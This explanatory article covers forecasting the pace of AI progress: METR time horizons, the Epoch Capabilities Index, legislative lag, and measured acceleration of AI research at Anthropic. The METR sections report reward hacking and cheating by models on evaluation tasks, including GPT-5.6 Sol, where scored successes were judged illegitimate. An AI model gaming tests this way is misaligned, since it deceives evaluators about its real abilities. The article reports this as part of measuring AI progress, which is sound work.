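# Forecasting the speed of AI-driven change and organising society's response

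## What is being forecast, and why speed matters for the response

Forecasting the speed of AI-driven change means estimating how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) will alter science, the economy and physical infrastructure such as power grids and factories. Most of the work concerns general-purpose AI, such as the models behind ChatGPT, which can write, program and answer questions across many subjects. The forecasters include researchers who test AI systems, economists, government planners and people with a record of accurate prediction in other fields.

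Their estimates matter because most of the ways a society can respond to a new technology take a long time to arrange. Parliaments take years to pass laws, and regulators take more years to hire staff and write standards. A government that expects a change to take thirty years can watch, consult and correct its mistakes as it goes. If it expects the same change within five years, it has to settle much more of its response beforehand, with less evidence. Experts disagree widely about which of these situations governments face. Some of this disagreement is about the facts, but some arises because people use "the pace of AI" to mean several different things.

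### Three speeds

Capability is what an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Researchers usually measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Adoption is the spread of AI into regular use by people, firms and governments, measured by user counts and surveys. Effects are the changes that follow in science, the economy and infrastructure, such as a drug that reaches patients sooner, a job that disappears or a new power station.

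AI capability and use do not grow at the same rate. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a planning document from the UK Government Office for Science, puts the length of software task that the best models could finish about half the time at roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. ChatGPT's weekly users grew fourfold over a somewhat shorter period, from about 200 million in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025. Neither figure measures AI's effects. For example, a weekly user may be running a company's accounts through ChatGPT or asking it a trivial question.

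An earlier edition of the Government Office for Science's AI scenarios treated job losses as part of adoption. After peer review, the office separated the two so as not to confuse how widely people use AI with how it affects employment. In two of the new scenarios, AI capabilities follow the same path and match most humans at most cognitive tasks by 2030. In one, labour markets adapt and the economy booms. In the other, firms push people out of most tasks and displacement is widespread. Someone who knew exactly how fast capabilities would grow would still not know which of the two to plan for.

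The speed of adoption also varies by country. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that leading AI systems have at least 700 million weekly users. They also found that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Capability often arrives first, then adoption, then effects, but not always. Some harms need hardly any adoption, since a single group could do enormous damage if AI helped it develop a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues describe how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Spending on infrastructure can also come before both capability and adoption. Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data centre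 investment in the expectation of capabilities and customers that do not exist yet.

### General-purpose technologies and their indirect effects

Economists often class AI with steam power, electricity and computers as a general-purpose technology. Under the usual definition, from a 1995 paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, such technologies spread through most of the economy, keep improving long after their introduction, and prompt further inventions in the industries that use them. Electricity, for example, reached nearly every industry and home, became cheaper to generate over decades, and enabled people to invent the refrigerator, the telephone exchange and the assembly line driven by electric motors.

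The inventions that build on a technology are harder to forecast than the technology itself. An engineer can measure and project a generator's output, but those measurements don't show when somebody else will think of the refrigerator, raise money and find customers. Similarly, researchers can test AI's capabilities now, but many of its eventual effects depend on products and ways of working that nobody has devised.

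Effects also differ in how directly they follow from the technology. A first-order effect is the direct result of using it, and a second-order effect comes from how people and institutions react to the direct results. The first-order effect of a navigation app, for example, is that a driver avoids a traffic jam. When thousands of drivers take the same advice, traffic moves onto quiet residential streets, the residents complain, and the council installs speed bumps or closes the road. The complaints and the council's response are second-order effects. Testing the app would have shown how well it finds routes but not that speed bumps would follow, which suggests why indirect effects are hard to foresee.

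### Probabilities, medians and doubling times

A probability forecast gives the chance, from 0 to 100%, that a stated event will happen by a stated date. The event has to be defined precisely enough that people can later agree on whether it happened. A single outcome rarely shows whether the forecast was good, because events given a 70% chance should still fail to happen three times in ten.

Forecasters use the word "median" in two ways. A person's median date for an event is the year by which that person thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A panel's median is the middle answer when all the members' answers are put in order. A phrase such as "the median expert's median year" uses both senses.

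The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from a regular survey of AI experts and proven forecasters, who were asked in April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The experts' forecast dates assume that this happens. Their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

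A forecaster who held exactly these views would put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The 2050 figure is 80% of 50%, because the date depends on a condition with an 80% probability. The chance would reach 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065. The spread deserves as much attention as the midpoint, since 26 years separate the conditional 25% and 75% dates. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed earlier forecasts from the same panel and found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the total variation, and uncertainty within each expert's own answers accounted for the other half.

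This definition of AGI is about capability and cost. The Forecasting Research Institute asked separately about effects, using a scale that ranks technologies by their impact on society. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI's impact will be comparable to that of a "technology of the century" such as electricity, and another 35% chance that it will be greater. So they think very large effects are likely by 2040, but give AGI perhaps a one in five chance by then. These forecasts are compatible because a technology can transform an economy without matching professionals at everything.

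Doubling time is how long a quantity growing at a steady percentage rate takes to double. A quantity with doubling time T grows by a factor of 2 raised to the power t/T over a period t. For example, savings that earn 7% a year double in about ten years, grow fourfold in twenty and eightfold in thirty. Because T is in the exponent, a modest error in T becomes a large error in the result after several doublings.

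### When an institution is late

Response lag is the time from the first usable warning of a problem until a measure against it takes effect. Warning time is the time from that warning until the problem arrives. An institution is late when its response lag exceeds its warning time. Legal scholars have long used the term "pacing problem" for the general difficulty that law changes more slowly than technology.

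An institution may respond late because it gets a warning late or because it acts on the warning slowly, and the two problems call for different remedies. When the warning comes late, much of the available time has gone before anyone starts work. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which concerns AI in control of robots and other machines, draws a similar distinction between observational and institutional lag. It adds a distributive lag, which it proposes to measure by the time that distributional adjustment takes.

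Legislation is the slowest common response, and its duration is the easiest to measure. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024), EU laws in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term took an average of 17 months when the institutions agreed at first reading and 39 months when they needed a second. In the United States, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, found that several enacted federal measures touching on AI took more than a year from proposal to enactment. The longest of their examples took 664 days, even though it was a fairly uncontroversial provision on research fellowships in flood forecasting that lists AI as a possible topic. These examples also leave out bills that never passed.

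The lag continues after a law is passed. The EU's AI Act, a broad law that sets stricter duties for riskier uses of AI, was proposed in April 2021. Parliament and the member states agreed on it in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, a little over three years after the proposal, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024). Duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment moved the date to December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities. This part of the law will have taken six years and eight months from proposal to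 application. Other parts applied sooner, with bans on practices such as social scoring taking effect in February 2025 and duties on makers of general-purpose models in August 2025.

Suppose a legislature needs three years to pass a law. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tracks a capability measure called the time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that an AI can complete with a given reliability, such as 50%. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 197 days since 2019, and about every 131 days since 2023. Over three years, the slower rate would give about 5.6 doublings, or about 47-fold growth, and the faster rate about 8.4 doublings, or about 330-fold growth. A five-minute time horizon would grow to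 about four hours at the slower rate and about 27 hours at the faster one.

| Time from proposal to law | Growth if doubling takes 197 days | Growth if doubling takes 131 days |
|---|---|---|
| 17 months (EU average, first reading) | 6-fold | 15-fold |
| 664 days (longest US example) | 10-fold | 34-fold |
| 3 years | 47-fold | 330-fold |
| 39 months (EU average, second reading) | 65-fold | 530-fold |

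This 330-fold growth is in a test measure, and it does not imply that AI will do 330 times as much work or cause 330 times as much disruption. One of the measure's developers, writing for METR (2026), warned that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. Even if an AI needs human help half as often, the remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take more labour to fix. The tests also consist mainly of self-contained software tasks with clear success criteria, whereas most jobs involve other people and knowledge that nobody has written down.

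The figures are uncertain even as projections of capability. They depend on a past trend continuing, and METR gives an uncertainty range of 107 to 161 days for the faster doubling time. Over three years, growth would be about 110-fold at the slow end of that range and about 1,200-fold at the fast end.

A law's assumptions about AI can become outdated when the way capability grows changes, even without wide adoption. Bengio and colleagues point to rules that decide which models need closer risk management by the amount of computing power used in training. Developers have since found ways to improve their models by using more computing power when the model answers a question, which may make such thresholds less effective.

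If a quantity doubles every 131 days and a legislature needs three years to act, the legislature has to start when the quantity is 1/330 of the level that will cause trouble. At that point, sensible people will say it is negligible. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma": acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The dilemma is much less severe when growth is slower. An effect that doubled every five years would increase by only about half over the same three years, and a legislature could respond on its ordinary timetable.

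Much therefore depends on how fast AI's effects grow, and experts disagree widely about this. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that transformative economic and social effects will take decades, as they did with electricity. If they are right, a law that takes three years to pass can still arrive in reasonable time and be amended later. On Forethought's view, technology would advance about ten times faster while elections, committee schedules and human learning stayed at about their current pace, so technology would change as much during three years of lawmaking as it previously did in about thirty.

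## How fast AI capabilities are growing

The doubling times of 197 and 131 days both come from METR's time-horizon measurements. They are the most widely discussed measure of AI progress, and many forecasts of what AI will do next start from them. The reliability of those forecasts depends a good deal on how METR makes these measurements.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they complete self-contained tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours make it a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

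An AI model then attempts each task six times, using software that lets it run commands and read the results. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones for reward hacking, in which a model gets credit by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. It uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one minute to two counts as the same step as going from one hour to two. In symbols:

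P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P(t) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which P(t) is 80%, where (t/h)^β equals 1/4.

For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, the 50% horizon is about 17.4 hours and the 80% horizon is about 3.1 hours, which implies a β of about 0.8. The same curve gives a 99% horizon of roughly three and a half minutes, but that figure is unreliable. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result substantially.

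The time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI can work unattended, as people often assume. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. A model with a 50% horizon of a given length may always succeed on some tasks of that length and always fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

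The people whom METR times are also new to the task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time.

### The 2026 revisions and the latest values

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the test suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 barely changed, from 196 days (interval 162 to 223) with the old tasks to 197 days with the new ones, although the new figure still relies on old estimates for the three earliest models.

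METR's estimate of the recent trend changed much more, with the doubling time since 2023 falling from 165 days (129 to 211) on the old tasks to 131 days on the new ones. Most of the change came from the choice of tasks. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. For models since 2024 alone, the estimated doubling time fell from 109 days to 89. A doubling time of 197 days means growth of about 3.6-fold a year, 131 days means 7-fold, and 89 days means 17-fold.

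METR corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, and its current fit since 2023 is 129 days (104 to 158), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists these values from METR's data file:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
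| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

The two columns rank the models differently. Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, so a firm that needs reliable work might prefer Gemini. The intervals overlap so much that even this difference in ranking is uncertain.

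METR updated its measurements again on 20 November 2026, using much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

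### Why the tests are running out

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, so METR could not put a firm upper limit on its abilities (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so a couple of chance results on those five can shift the whole upper end of the curve. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours with that suite are unreliable.

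The estimates of how long people take are also least reliable for the long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and estimated the rest. The November suite has longer tasks, but most of its human times are estimates too. This is hard to avoid, because timing several experts on a month-long task would be expensive and take longer than the gap between some model releases.

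Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate. In June 2026, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

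In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that it timed a very small and biased sample of people. A re-analysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, suggests that errors in the human times affect the estimated horizons much more than their growth rate. An error as large as the typical spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, all the horizons double and the growth rate does not change.

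An error that grows with task length would be more serious. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the times recorded for those tasks would be too short, and the true growth rate would be higher than measured. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. The growth rate still looks more reliable than any single model's horizon, but only for tasks of the type METR uses.

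### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any single benchmark eventually becomes too easy, so the research group Epoch AI combines many of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical model assigns each AI model an ability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a measure of how sharply scores rise with ability. An AI model's predicted score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all these values together, choosing those that best fit the known scores.

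Epoch can compare models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks. Suppose an old model scored 60% on an easy benchmark, a new model scored 60% on a hard one, and a third model scored 90% on the easy one and 20% on the hard one. The third model's scores show how much harder the hard benchmark is, and so roughly how much more capable the new model is than the old one.

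Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a model at 165 is not 10% better than one at 150, just as 22°C is not 10% hotter than 20°C.

The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that Epoch estimates the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and that OpenAI's internal version shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At those rates, the best score rises by 20 points, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, in about 15 to 17 months.

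The index and the time horizon show much the same rate of growth. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that a five-point rise on the index corresponds to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If the index rises 14 points a year, the time horizon doubles every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure for the period since 2023. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the rule comes from models that METR had measured.

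### Whether growth has sped up

On a logarithmic chart, steady exponential growth is a straight line and faster-than-exponential growth curves upward. People can easily see a bend in a handful of points, and a flexible enough curve will fit any set of points. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) therefore compared curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them.

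Epoch used four measures: its own index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight candidate curves to each, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error on the later results, then added one more observation and repeated the exercise. The main score was the average error over the following six months. Epoch also dropped observations to see whether the best curve changed, and prepared the data in four different ways, with similar conclusions.

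The index, the time horizon and the mathematics benchmarks all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across the three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering and began to appear in late 2024. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line fit best. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change.

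On any one measure, several curves that keep getting steeper predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines. The pair of lines implies a single step up to a faster but steady pace, while the curves imply that the pace keeps rising. This makes forecasting difficult, because they nearly match over the past two years but differ enormously over the next five. Epoch concluded that it could not pin down a precise growth rate.

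Some of the apparent speed-up might also come from METR's scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes turned out to be hardly more difficult than tasks that take people two minutes. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same distance.

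The best models crossed most of that easy stretch between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes in March 2023, and OpenAI's o1, at about 40 minutes in December 2024, so growth in those years probably looks faster than it was. The easy stretch does not explain the growth since then, because difficulty rises steadily across the range that later models covered. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4.9 hours in November 2025, almost three doublings beyond o1 in under a year.

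### From test scores to dependable work

The three measures that sped up all consist largely of programming and mathematics. In both, a computer can check the answer, so developers can train a model by letting it try millions of problems and rewarding correct answers. This method works less well on tasks where nobody can check the answer quickly, and progress on those may have been slower.

METR's November update included a few such tasks. In one, models designed new AI tests, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving here too. METR graded Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Two grades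 a year apart are not enough to estimate a growth rate.

Passing an automatic check is also a lower standard than doing a job well. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard coding benchmark, checks whether a model's fixes for real problems in open-source software pass the project's tests. METR's *Notes* reported in March 2026 that the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed. In February, OpenAI had also said that models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training, and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

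The companies' own records suggest that AI agents' time horizons are much shorter on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's AI agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A logistic curve through those two figures crosses 50% at a little over two hours, compared with about 40 hours for the best models on METR's tasks. Naam estimates the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's real tasks, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes for Google's. Extrapolations from the benchmarks gave horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

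Part of that gap comes from differences in how task length is measured. METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert on the project may be up to ten times faster. That still leaves a factor of three or four, which presumably reflects how messy real work is. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies. This is harder to establish, because researchers may give models more difficult work as they improve, and the success rate would then understate the progress.

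An average score can also hide how often a model fails at something simple. Google released a benchmark called Humanity's First Exam in November 2026 to measure this. It has 544 questions across 20 basic abilities, all easy for people. In one example from Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, the model is shown a neon sign and must give the colour of the third letter of each word. The benchmark tests whether a model gets such a question, and slight variations of it, right every time, whereas most tests measure only whether it can succeed once. The difference can be large, since a model that is right on 95% of independent tries would be right ten times in a row only 60% of the time. Google reports that the best models made significant progress on the benchmark over the six months before its release.

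Small error rates also add up over a long job. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish a 20-step job without a mistake only 54% of the time. At 99% per step, it will do so 82% of the time. Agents can sometimes improve these success rates by noticing and repairing their own mistakes.

Public data can understate how capable the best models are. METR does not test every model, and developers use their best ones internally before release. Early in 2026, METR estimated that the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and that the companies' internal models probably had one of 16 hours or more. Public data may also understate the growth rate. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the trend can look unchanged based on public models alone, while the unreleased models that METR saw at Anthropic show faster growth.

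### What the two doubling times imply

If the 50% horizon was 40 hours in November 2026, it would have to grow 50-fold, or double about 5.6 times, to reach 2,000 hours, which is about a year of one person's work. If it keeps growing at one of METR's two rates, this would take 739 days with a doubling time of 131 days, or 1,112 days with a doubling time of 197 days.

| 50% time horizon | Doublings from 40 hours | If doubling takes 131 days | If doubling takes 197 days |
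|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | November 2028 | December 2029 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | February 2030 | September 2031 |

Each doubling adds 66 days to the gap between the two forecasts, so they are less than five months apart for the working month and 19 months apart for the ten working years. The 40-hour starting point is also uncertain. If it is wrong by the factor of 2.3 from ErnestScribbler's re-analysis, every date moves by about five months at the faster rate and eight months at the slower one.

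Recent experience is some reason to take the faster column seriously. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra used the past trend to predict a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40 hours. Within weeks METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). By November the measured horizon was about 40 hours, although on a different set of tasks.

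The table gives dates for benchmark tasks, but for most purposes the date that matters is when AI can do real work of the same length. If real-task horizons stay about 17 times shorter, as the OpenAI figures suggest, they trail by roughly four doublings. That delays every date in the table by a year and a half at the faster rate and by more than two years at the slower one. For tasks that take a working year, this delay is larger than the difference between the dates given by the two doubling times. If Naam is right that the gap between benchmark and real tasks is growing, the delay will be longer still.

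## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The dates in that table assume that the doubling time stays constant. It would shorten if AI sped up AI research, because each generation of models would help researchers produce the next one sooner. Some feedback of this kind has long existed, since programmers use software to write better software. The important question for forecasting is whether the feedback is now strong enough to keep progress accelerating by itself.

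People often discuss AI speeding up its own development as recursive self-improvement. In the strict sense, the term means that AI develops more capable AI, which then does the same, with little or no human work. Some people also use it for any feedback from AI's capabilities to its own development, and METR (2026) blames these differing definitions for a lot of confusion. Progress could speed up a good deal before anything meets the strict definition.

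### A simple model of the feedback loop

A standard economic model of research has two main quantities. A is the level of technology, which here means the efficiency of AI algorithms. If A doubles, developers can reach the same capability with half the computing power. R is research effort, which includes researchers, the computers they use for experiments, and any AI models that do research. The model is:

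dA/dt = A^(1−b) R^k

Dividing both sides by A gives the technology's growth rate, R^k / A^b.

The exponent k measures how much research speeds up when effort increases. Doubling the effort doubles the pace if k is 1, but raises it by only 41% if k is 0.5, perhaps because teams duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If b is 1, the growth rate halves each time A doubles, unless effort increases. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep progress steady.

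If AI supplies the effort, so that R grows in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(k−b). It rises over time if k is greater than b and falls if k is smaller. For example, if k is 1 and b is 0.5, the growth rate doubles when A quadruples, and if the two values are swapped, it halves.

In the first case, each doubling of A takes about 71% as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the infinitely many later doublings would all fit into the following two and a half years. Physical limits would stop any real technology well before that, but progress could far exceed its old trend before those limits stopped it.

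A measured acceleration in AI progress does not by itself show that the feedback loop between AI and AI research can sustain it, because a temporary acceleration can look the same at the start. Suppose AI doubles research effort this year but never becomes any more useful to researchers. The growth rate jumps, then falls back as ideas get harder to find.

### How strong the loop has been

In practice, research effort need not grow in proportion to A, since AI is only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split the loop into three links and multiply their strengths. Progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1.

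The first link is the return to research, k/b in the model above. When growth is steady, this return equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper takes both to have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. Another link is how much algorithmic efficiency adds to capability. Data from Epoch AI imply that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index.

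Nobody has measured the remaining link, from capability back to research effort, well. The paper calculates that, for this link to be strong enough, each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

As a rough comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude, which over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the effect per point is increasing. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

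The calculation is sensitive to its inputs. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting every stage of development. If research effort still only triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so a 9% gain would be enough. If staff have really become only twice as productive, the gain is about 4% per point, below both thresholds. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration very loose and a first draft in their METR note.

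### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has since looked for the acceleration inside Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, followed 11 weeks of access to the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

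The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR, as quoted by Zvi, estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

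The figure of 1.9 is an acceleration factor, the current rate of progress divided by an earlier reference rate. Based on all its evidence, METR also judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

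METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far.

"80% of a doubling" can mean two things. If the contributions add, AI supplied 0.8 of the rise in the rate from 1 to 2, so AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.8. But causes of growth often multiply, and then it makes more sense to split the acceleration on a logarithmic scale. AI then contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, and the other causes contribute a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, which together multiply to 2. The choice matters little here because METR's range for the whole acceleration is much wider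 than the gap between 1.7 and 1.8.

METR also looked for bottlenecks, steps that limit overall progress because they cannot speed up as much as the others. It saw no significant ones in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

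### How far to trust the estimate

The public cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions by saying that details of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. This may be a good reason for secrecy, but outsiders still have to rely on METR's judgement.

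The benchmark estimate also depends on how METR analyses the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods, and a figure of 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

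METR says it might have overestimated the acceleration because the index, like the public benchmarks, consists mostly of tasks with easily checked answers, and because Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, some growth rates seem to have risen further very recently, and the index has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world impact.

Anthropic's own estimates were similar. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report with a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated from one of its indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. This agreement is some reassurance that METR did not misread the company's data, but it is not independent evidence, because both estimates draw on the company's records.

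Progress has also sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best score on the index rose by 90% in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and to training by reward. One new training method can therefore have an effect as large as the one METR measured at Anthropic. METR's reference period begins around then, so METR is probably not counting the same speed-up again, but another new method could have caused part of the recent one. The 80% figure is METR's judgement about this, and it is much less certain than the acceleration itself.

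### From individual productivity to overall progress

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports informal polls in which Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had reported half that gain with Claude Mythos 5.

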